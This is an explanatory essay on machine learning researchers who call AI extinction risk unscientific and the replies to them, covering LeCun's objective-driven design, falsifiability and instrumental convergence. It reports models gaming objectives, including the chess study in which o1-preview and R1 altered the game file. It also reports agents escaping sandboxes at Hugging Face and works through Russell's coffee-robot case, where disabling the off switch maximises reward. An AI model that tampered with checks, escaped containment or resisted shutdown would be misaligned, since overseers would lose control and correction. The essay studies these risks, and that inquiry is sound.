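# Machine learning researchers who call AI extinction risk unscientific: their arguments and the replies

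## Which researchers call AI extinction risk unscientific, and what do they mean?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help cause, the death of all humans. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data rather than follow hand-written rules, disagree about it publicly and often heatedly. Proponents, who think the risk deserves serious attention, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. LeCun is the best known of the sceptics, who call the idea baseless, science fiction or impossible to test.

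Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which machines make the decisions and people cannot take back that power. Speakers on both sides switch between "extinction", "existential risk", "takeover" and "loss of control", so it helps to check which outcome a quotation refers to.

### The claim under attack

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig,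 who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. The leaders of Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, did not.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* to one short sentence. It explained on the statement's page that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might make this easier. But the sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

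Much more specific warnings came in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that both firms were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 million views for the post. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he left before any of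 his shares vested, which bears on whether he had a financial motive.

Several colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected further posts, some of them more guarded. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but saw many ways for AI to go badly. On 14 September a former Google DeepMind employee gave a similar warning, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* (2026). A Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a doom loop.

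Coxon and Hubinger were warning about future AI systems. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction". Hubinger also thought the risk from present models was low. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces a post in which he wrote that he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. The proponents' claim is therefore a forecast about machines that do not exist yet, which explains much of the appeal of calling it unscientific.

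### The sceptics from 2019 to 2024

The dispute predates ChatGPT. In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*, arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. LeCun, a professor at New York University, was then chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta) and has since left to found AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that, of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, he is the only one without deep worries about AI's risks.

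Most of the sceptics' well-known statements date from the middle of 2023, when fear of AI had suddenly become respectable. In March of that year, about 1,100 technologists and researchers had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems. In June, 42 percent of 119 chief executives at a Yale meeting said that AI could destroy humanity within ten years. That same week, at a press event in Paris on 13 June, LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He said there was "no question" that machines would one day outsmart people, but that this was many years off and experts could keep such machines safe.

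Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, agreed with him and called the conversation "unhinged", in an article that the blog Bingelt (2023) reposted on 19 June. Andrew Ng had already responded to the extinction statement within about a week of its release. Ng helped to start Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the online teaching company Coursera, and many engineers who learned the subject from him take his opinion seriously. He said he respected the scientists who had signed, but he titled his letter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*

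At a sold-out Munk Debate in Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall on 22 June, Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter in March. Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has worked on analogical reasoning and complex systems and wrote *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), as Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* notes.

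Von Wendt (2023) summarises the four positions in detail in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, though he opposes the sceptics and admits that he is heavily biased. By his account, Mitchell called the proponents' worries "ungrounded speculations", and LeCun thought an AI catastrophe about as likely as death by asteroid. In his summary, the two had largely different reasons for rejecting the risk. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible, though some elements were still missing, and expected people to keep it under control. Mitchell expected AI to remain below the human level for a long time.

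The audience voted before and after the debate. In the first vote, 67 percent supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said the debate might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers asked people to cast the second vote by email. It is not known how many replied. Von Wendt first reported a result of 61 to 39, and a reader later supplied the organisers' corrected tally of 64 to 36. Because the side that gains ground wins, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a victory for LeCun and Mitchell, although almost two thirds of those who voted still supported the motion. With an unknown number of replies, a swing of that size could easily be chance. Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but the share could be higher, because people who switched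 in opposite directions cancel out in the net figure.

Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and machine learning at McGill University and at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio then directed, replied to the extinction statement that year in an essay with several co-authors. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the further ahead anyone looks, the faster the unknowns multiply, until plans based on the forecast become impractical, and that it is better to debate the harms AI can do in the near term. Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, wrote in *The RenAIssance* (2023) that people who present AI as a danger to humanity's survival rely more on sensationalism than on "rational and scientific substance". A nearly identical text, The National's *AI is fundamentally changing how we gain knowledge and solve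 problems* (2023), compares the AI threat with Hiroshima, Covid-19 and melting glaciers, and places it "firmly in the realm of science fiction".

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he answered that this was "complete B.S." According to TechSpot, he argued that large language models, the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie ChatGPT and similar systems, lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and any understanding of the physical world, and that more advanced versions would not gain them either. He still thought machines would reach human ability by some other route, so his remark was narrower than it sounded.

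### The exchanges of autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation brought the sceptics back into the news. On 17 September Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He also accused the industry of stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. He had made the same accusation at a United States Senate forum in December 2023, where he put the odds of extinction from AI at roughly one in 10 million over a century. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, objects that the European Union's AI Act already names loss of control among the risks it covers. That is true, but legislators can write a risk into law without proof that it is real, so the objection does little to weaken Ng's claim.

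LeCun spoke to *Fortune* for a 1 October article whose headline attributes to him "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the text, the phrase refers to recent incidents in which AI agents, systems that take a series of actions with tools, got out of hand, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini does report that he is not worried "at all" about extinction, which means much the same. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, called an AI takeover of the world mere science fiction and said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Coxon and Hubinger would agree with him about present AI, but they disagree with him about what comes next and how fast.

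Michael I. Jordan, professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the founders of modern machine learning, has complained since 2019 about the term "artificial intelligence". In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) asked him whether superintelligence was an absurd concept. Jordan replied that it was "not absurd" but "a science-fiction term". He then criticized Hinton's argument. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain learns, that they can reproduce this in silicon and copy it without limit, and that the copies will pool what they learn until superintelligence results. "None of the steps in this argument is credible", Jordan said. He explained little in the interview about why he thinks each step fails, and Hinton might well describe his own argument differently.

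Warnings increased in November, and one came from Meta itself. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. On 11 November, Hinton passed on a warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and said he would take it to a group of government leaders. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) explains that Christiano fears a takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth in place of humans. This is an existential risk in the wide sense, because people could in principle survive it, so a sceptic who replies that humanity will not die out has not addressed Christiano's concern.

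### Three things "unscientific" can mean

The sceptics' favourite phrase is "science fiction", which doesn't specify what is wrong with the claim. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed a more precise standard, that a scientific claim must be **falsifiable**, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. If a neighbour says the number 12 bus never comes before eight, anyone who catches it at ten to eight has refuted her. If she says instead that the bus comes when it is ready, she rules out no arrival time, so none could prove her wrong and her claim doesn't help anyone catch the bus.

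A **testable** claim is one that some observation people can actually make would render more or less likely. Testable claims are often falsifiable in Popper's sense too, but a claim can be one without the other. "The bus is usually late" is testable because a month of notes would count heavily for or against it, even though no single observation contradicts it. "The driver of the first bus on 3 March 1952 was humming" is falsifiable because a passenger on that bus could have contradicted it, but if nobody wrote anything down, no one can test it now. Much of ordinary science, including weather forecasting, makes claims like the one about late buses, and few working scientists would reject them for failing Popper's stricter demand.

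A researcher who calls the extinction claim unscientific may mean only that it is false. But a false claim can still be scientific. Astronomers were able to reject the claim that the sun circles the Earth because it was falsifiable. A researcher who thinks the extinction claim is false needs to give reasons, such as that designers will keep control of their machines or that the machines will never be capable enough to pose such a risk, and the facts may or may not support those reasons.

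The complaint may instead be that nobody has produced good evidence. This is a weaker complaint, since a claim without evidence can still be true, and it can go out of date. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he had no convincing mechanism. They accepted it in the 1960s, after measurements of the sea floor supported it. A sceptic who found no evidence for extinction risk in 2023 therefore has to look again in 2026, and should be able to say beforehand what would count as evidence.

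The most serious charge is that the claim cannot be tested, so no experiment, accident or decade without incident would make it any more or less likely. If that is right, a confident denial of the risk is as untestable as the warning, and anyone who makes this charge cannot consistently say that the evidence shows the risk to be tiny. Ng, who puts the risk at one in 10 million, evidently thinks it can be estimated, whatever the merits of his number.

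The quotations seldom make clear which of these the speaker means, and sometimes one person means more than one. Mitchell's "ungrounded speculations" could mean that there is no evidence or that there could never be any. When asked in Paris in 2023 whether AI would take over the world, LeCun gave a plain no. He also compared questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one, which sounds much more like an argument that nobody can know yet.

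## Do designers decide what an AI system aims at?

When LeCun told his Paris audience that AI would not take over the world, he had an argument about design behind him, and he applies it even to machines cleverer than people. In the spring of 2023, in an exchange on Twitter, he called it preposterous that intelligent systems would inevitably want to dominate humans, or would destroy humanity through negligence. They "would have to be specifically designed to do so", he wrote, and people will obviously design them not to. Step by step, the argument is this:

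1. A machine has only the objectives that people give it. An objective is the quantity that people train or program an AI system to increase or reduce, such as the score in a game or the length of a journey.
2. A machine would therefore try to take over only if somebody had designed it to want that.
3. Nobody sensible will design such a machine.
4. So people can build machines more intelligent than themselves without fear of a takeover.

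The disagreement over whether designers decide what an AI system aims at is about facts, because engineers can build a machine, give it an objective and watch what it does. LeCun says the extinction claim is false, and his reasons can be tested against evidence.

Some people, such as terrorists, might want a destructive machine. LeCun answers that good people will have powerful AI systems too, and will use them to stop the bad ones. Steve Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI systems safe motives, replies in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that this assumes somebody knows how to build a good AI system. He also thinks LeCun treats the work of making AI safe as if it were already done. Fires in a city may seldom spread from house to house, but the fire chief can't treat fire as a minor problem, because fires stay small only as long as the brigade does its job.

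People choose the formula used to train a machine, but what the finished system does also depends on what it has learned, which nobody writes by hand. This is an objection to the claim that a machine has only the objectives people give it.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun's 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", describes the kind of machine he has in mind. He calls the approach objective-driven AI.

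Its central component is a **world model**, which predicts the results of actions. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun explains that the model takes the state of the world at one moment and an action the system might perform, and predicts the state at the next moment. The system can chain these predictions to test a long plan without carrying it out. People do much the same when they picture a sofa going round the bend in a staircase before they lift it.

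The system also needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones, and for this it has a **cost**, a number that it tries to make as small as possible. LeCun's slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), divide the cost in two. The task objective measures how far a predicted state is from the goal. The guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", in other words fixed penalties for harmful actions. If the world model predicts that a plan will lead through the states s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the system looks for the plan that minimises

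task cost(s_N) + guardrail cost(s₁) + guardrail cost(s₂) + … + guardrail cost(s_N)

The guardrails apply at every step of a plan, so a plan that reaches its goal by doing something terrible scores badly. LeCun's example is a journey from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level of the system tries to reduce the distance to Paris and sets getting to the airport as a subgoal. A lower level plans how to get to the street and find a taxi, and guardrails apply at each level.

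This is a form of model predictive control, which has run oil refineries for decades. The main difference, as Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, is that LeCun's system learns its world model from data. It also learns part of its cost. The designers hard-wire the other part, which LeCun calls the intrinsic cost. This rises when the system suffers damage or breaks a behavioural rule, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* compares it to discomfort. Because no system can predict its whole future, a second module, the critic, learns to estimate how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead, much as a chess player who cannot calculate as far as checkmate judges the position from experience.

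This design is attractive because its safety does not depend on whether the machine learned to behave well in training. In a post criticising Bengio, who wants advanced AI to have no goals of its own, LeCun wrote that "by construction" his kind of system must fulfil the goal people give it and obey the guardrails. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the passage. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun considers submission to humans and empathy the two essential guardrails, and would add many simple ones, such as not running people over. He compares these guardrails to animal instincts.

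### Why the argument leaves out large language models

LeCun does not claim that designers control large language models in this way. In the same post, he calls them "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. In his Harvard slides he calls them "not controllable" and supports this with a calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens stays on course about 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1 percent of the time.

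The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at every token and that the model can never recover from one. Newer models often go back and correct themselves, so the formula overstates the problem. LeCun now sounds less severe. 박 reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further on chosen examples) so that they do not give dangerous answers. But on his slides he contrasts fine-tuning with safety "by design", and fine-tuning falls far short of making dangerous answers impossible.

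Coxon and Hubinger worry about successors to the language models their own companies build. LeCun's design argument gives them no reassurance unless the industry moves away from language models. He expects that it will have to, because he believes language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and in the *Daedalus* conversation he says that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still necessary. But if language models do reach that level, then by his own account people will have built very capable machines that they cannot control.

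LeCun's guarantee therefore concerns a machine that nobody has yet built with anything near human ability. Critics often accuse people who warn of extinction risk of speculating about machines that do not exist, and the same objection applies to his guarantee. In the *Daedalus* conversation, LeCun compares scientists to the heads of a research staff of machines, some cleverer than their employers, and says that "we will still be their boss". People can manage staff cleverer than themselves because the staff mostly cooperate, but the two sides disagree about whether machines would.

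### What the designers of a delivery robot control

Suppose somebody builds a delivery robot to LeCun's recipe. The cost it minimizes is the journey time in minutes plus 100 times the estimated chance of hitting someone. Route A takes 10 minutes, and the world model estimates a 0.01 chance of a collision, so the cost is 10 + 100 × 0.01 = 11. Route B follows an empty towpath and takes 14 minutes with no chance of hitting anyone, so the cost is 14, and the robot takes route A.

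Now suppose the true chance on route A is 0.2, because a school has opened there since the robot's training. The true cost of route A is then 10 + 100 × 0.2 = 30, more than twice that of the towpath. Nobody designed the robot to endanger children, and it obeyed its designers in the sense that it minimised the cost they had written. They controlled the formula, but the world model had learned the 0.01 from data.

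The designers might give safety more weight. With a weight of 100, the robot prefers route A whenever it estimates the risk there at less than 4 percent. With a weight of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.4 percent, and the robot would take the towpath because it estimates the risk on route A at 1 percent. But if its world model had put that risk at 0.1 percent, the robot would still take route A, and if it had put the risk at zero, no weight would change its choice. A flat ban on routes with a risk above 2 percent has the same weakness, since the robot's estimate of 1 percent would still permit route A.

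A better remedy, mentioned in LeCun's Harvard slides, is for the system to estimate how uncertain its predictions are and plan for the worst case instead of the average. If the world model estimated the risk on route A at between 0 and 0.2, the worst case would have a cost of 30 and the robot would take the towpath. But the range is also a learned estimate, and machine learning systems are often overconfident in situations unlike their training data, where designers most need a wide range.

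More planning can make things worse. If ten routes all take 10 minutes and all carry a true risk of 0.05, but the world model's estimates of that risk are scattered between 0 and 0.1, the robot will choose the route with the lowest estimate, which is the one whose danger the model most underestimates. With a thousand routes to search, it will probably find one with an even larger error. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, and it affects anyone who picks the best-looking option from a long list of uncertain ones.

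A road accident is far less serious than human extinction. Carmakers accept errors of this sort and reduce them by testing, and LeCun expects AI developers to do the same, although proponents doubt that developers would always find the flaws in time. But a robot can do serious harm that nobody designed it to do, so LeCun's second step fails at least for negligence, which his 2023 remark covered along with malice.

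### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Machine learning researchers have met the same difficulty in their own laboratories, and they distinguish two forms of it.

**Specification gaming** happens when a system does well on the objective as written, but in a way its designers did not want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic, described a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The reward was the game's own score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled it, hitting them each time they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into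 other boats and never finished the race, yet on average the program scored 20 percent higher than human players. Clark and Amodei had chosen the objective themselves, assuming that a high score would mean the boat raced well.

In a more recent case, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, told several language models to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer's command line (*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which both work through a problem in writing before they answer, often tried to tamper with the game, for instance by altering the file that recorded the position. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The instruction did not mention fair play, so a sceptic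 may reasonably call it badly written. The experiment is a good example for the same reason, since people leave most of what they want out of their instructions.

LeCun made a similar comment about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He told Forlini that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them. He thinks such incidents are entirely preventable. But if the agents did exactly what people asked and still broke in, choosing the objective was not enough to control what they did.

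In **goal misgeneralisation**, the objective may be sound, but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with it in training, and the difference appears only when circumstances change. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simple platform game called *CoinRun*. The program's character must get past pits and monsters to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program still dodged the monsters and jumped the pits with skill, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. If the new levels had merely confused it, it would have fallen into the pits.

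The researchers made the failure much rarer simply by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels. They could do this because they knew which two things the training had failed to separate. Nobody could list everything that happened to coincide in the training of a system that operates across all of human society.

LeCun can reply that these examples don't apply to his design. The chess players were language models, and his Harvard slides advise researchers to replace reinforcement learning with planning based on a world model, except for corrections. His design also differs from the *CoinRun* program, which after training was a set of habits with no record that coins were the goal. In LeCun's design the cost function remains part of the working machine, and the planner consults it before every action, so a machine built to seek coins would keep checking for coins.

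The critic, however, learns from experience. If every coin the machine had found lay on the right, the critic could well learn to predict lower future costs for moving right. The old mistake would then return in long plans, where the system relies most on the critic. The hard-wired cost would register that no coin had turned up, and the critic could then correct its prediction. That is good enough for coins, but a correction after the event is not much use when the guardrail is meant to prevent a disaster.

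### Can anyone hard-wire empathy?

A rule against running people over is easy to state, and engineers already know roughly how to make a machine detect a person in the road. Empathy and submission to humans are much harder to turn into a formula. Byrnes's longer critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collects everything the 2022 paper says about the intrinsic cost. The paper makes a handful of suggestions, for example that the cost might fall when the machine sees joy in nearby humans or when people praise it, and rise when nearby humans are in pain.

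Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer would do this. People could watch video from the machine's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a human nearby is experiencing joy or is in pain. The engineer would train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze it so that it could never change, and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. But the network would have learned from ordinary scenes, and a capable machine might bring about extraordinary ones. Byrnes imagines humans strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip, thanking the machine for it. The network might well give this scene the highest ratings for joy, company and praise and the lowest for pain. He also imagines a machine that edits films of happy people until an odd texture in the picture produces an extremely high score. A machine that searches widely for low costs will tend to find the places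 where the network is wrong.

In his paper, LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it, because otherwise the machine might drift towards bad behaviour. This would preserve a faulty guardrail as well as a good one. In Dawid and LeCun's account, culture, norms and other people influence the finer points of right and wrong through the critic, so much of what people would call the machine's morals would be in a part that its designers do not write.

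Byrnes admits that he is guessing. LeCun's paper gives the matter only a few sentences, LeCun may have something better in mind, and nobody has built the machine or seen how it fails. Byrnes also grants that a solution may well exist, because evolution gave most people some concern for others, and some mechanism must produce it. He and LeCun therefore agree that designers could in principle build a machine that cares about people. LeCun writes as if the details can wait, as they can for the rest of an early sketch. Byrnes replies that if biologists proposed to create a new intelligent species, they would first have to address whether it would care about humans. His comparison is fair if LeCun's machines would be as capable as LeCun hopes.

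### Mitchell's reply to Russell

Melanie Mitchell has a different reason for thinking that machines will not pursue our goals in monstrous ways. Her 2019 article *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a response to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* from the same year, quotes Russell's example of a superintelligent climate control system. People ask the system to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and it decides to reduce the human population to zero.

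Mitchell doubts that a machine could surpass every human in general wisdom and social skill and still fail to see that nobody wanted what it was doing. She argues that human intelligence is strongly integrated, so emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest of it. If people ever build a machine with general intelligence, which she thought would take "many decades, if not centuries", she expects its objectives to develop along with its other abilities as it lives among humans. She also expects common sense and social judgment to restrain it, because it would not be generally intelligent without them. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Neurons carry out complex calculations all the time, but people cannot direct those calculations to add up a grocery bill. In the same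 way, she thinks, a machine may not be able to combine human understanding with the speed and single-mindedness of a calculator.

She admits that she cannot prove this. In her article, she also calls worries about superintelligence science fiction until researchers understand intelligence better, but her own forecast of how a thinking machine would turn out depends on the same missing knowledge.

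Mitchell is right that a machine clever enough to wipe out humanity would know that people objected, but Russell's argument allows for this. In *Human Compatible* he attributes the danger to building machines that pursue a fixed objective. Such a machine may understand that people want it to stop, but their wishes are not part of its objective, so this knowledge gives it no reason to stop. The knowledge may even help it anticipate what they will do. Proponents add that almost any objective gives a machine some reason to avoid being switched off, an example of what they call an instrumental goal. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by observing them. If people reached for the off switch, such a machine would treat this as evidence that it was about to do something wrong, and would let them use it.

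Russell and Mitchell agree that it is a bad idea to give a very intelligent machine a fixed objective. Russell thinks engineers will have to work hard to avoid doing so, while Mitchell thinks general intelligence will take care of the problem by itself. Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* attributes their disagreement to two meanings of "common sense": knowing how things are, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and being moved by how things ought to be, such as not murdering a friend to take his belongings. Some people have plenty of the first and little of the second, such as a successful con artist who understands very well what his victims want.

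Language models have made this easier to examine than it was in 2019. They show that a machine can learn a good deal about human wishes from text, and any of the leading chatbots would reject the plan to save the climate by abolishing humanity. Mitchell's instinct was right on this point. But in the chess experiment, o1-preview wrote during one game that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It had clearly stated the difference between the instruction and the spirit of the game, and it followed the instruction. Mitchell could answer that o1-preview lacked the kind of general intelligence she was writing about, but she would then have to explain how anyone could recognise that intelligence other than by its good behaviour.

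Mitchell and LeCun argued on the same side of a debate in Toronto in 2023, but their reasons conflict. LeCun's design requires goals and intelligence to be separable. A separate "cost module" sets the machine's goals, and engineers can write whatever they like into it without changing how well the machine understands the world. The general idea is known as the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. Mitchell denies it. If she is right, nobody will be able to hard-wire the guardrails of a generally intelligent machine, and its designers will influence its aims roughly as parents influence a child's. LeCun's view would remove her reason for confidence, because it implies that intelligence does not bring decent goals with it.

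A sceptic might argue that AI systems will have good goals whether or not goals are separable from intelligence. If they are separable, engineers will install good ones, and if they are not, good ones will develop on their own. But engineers can install good goals only if they know how to write them down, and Russell and Byrnes, who both accept that goals are separable, doubt that anyone yet knows how. Growing up in human society, with human emotions and common sense, does not reliably produce good goals either, since tyrants grew up that way too.

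## Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

If goals are separable from intelligence, as LeCun's design requires, a machine could be smarter than everyone alive and have no wish to rule anybody. LeCun considers the opposite assumption, that a superior mind will naturally seek to dominate, the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk from AI. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019.

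### The argument from evolution

LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which wired the goals of surviving and reproducing into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence evolved because it served those goals, as horns and claws did. It also helped our primate ancestors, who were often violent, to rise within their groups, which is why people find it hard to picture intelligence without ambition. But LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. AI systems never had to struggle for survival, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

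LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary. The females do not seek dominance, and the males fight only occasionally. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that even among humans, those who seek power are rarely the smartest. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in 2018, writing in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

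In a 2023 social media post, LeCun wrote that even after AI systems become more intelligent than humans, humans will still be the "apex species", meaning the species that sets the overall agenda. He argued that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate because they live in hierarchical groups, while orangutans, which do not, are "pretty darn smart" but lack that drive. He again compared AI systems to clever staff, this time a politician's, and said that most such staff have no desire to replace their boss.

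This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to enjoy power or resent its makers. A few species of ape and elephant are a small sample, but one clever animal without the urge to dominate is enough to show that intelligence doesn't require it. The remark about clever people who don't rule is weaker, because it compares people with other people. Their abilities differ far less than those of humans and apes, and humans do hold power over apes.

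The orangutan is an awkward example for LeCun. It is critically endangered, largely because people hunt it and clear its forests for timber and oil palms. Plantation owners can destroy its habitat to sell palm oil without any urge to dominate apes.

### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook and argued with several of the field's leading researchers in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

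The commenter Elliot Olds objected that LeCun had never addressed his opponents' main point, which concerns instrumental goals. These are goals sought only because they help with other goals. If people told a capable machine to make as much money as possible on the stock market, Olds wrote, it would resist a shutdown, because a machine that is off cannot trade, and it would try to gain power, because power helps to make money. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few such goals help with almost any final goal. It goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and to Nick Bostrom, and it does not require an inborn drive.

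Stuart Russell then offered a minimal example using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. Such a model consists of a set of possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. In Russell's example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. He gave the robot no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and he called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

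In a milder version of the argument, the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 0.1 chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way. The robot can disable its off switch, but the lost time would reduce that value by 0.02.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

A robot that maximises its expected reward will disable the switch if doing so reduces that reward by less than the risk of being switched off does. This condition is a small correction to Russell's version. Staying on is worth 0.1 to the robot only because it cannot deliver coffee when it is off, and the result would be the same if its job were posting a letter or watering the plants.

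LeCun objected later in the thread that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than hardwired ones, or else orangutans would try to dominate too. The numbers partly support him, because staying on is worth a tenth as much as the coffee. But the machine still has reason to protect its ability to stay on if that is worth more than the 0.02 it gives up to do so. Orangutans may show no drive to dominate because an animal that lives alone in a forest gains little from dominance, and a machine with a job to finish among people could gain much more.

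### LeCun's five answers

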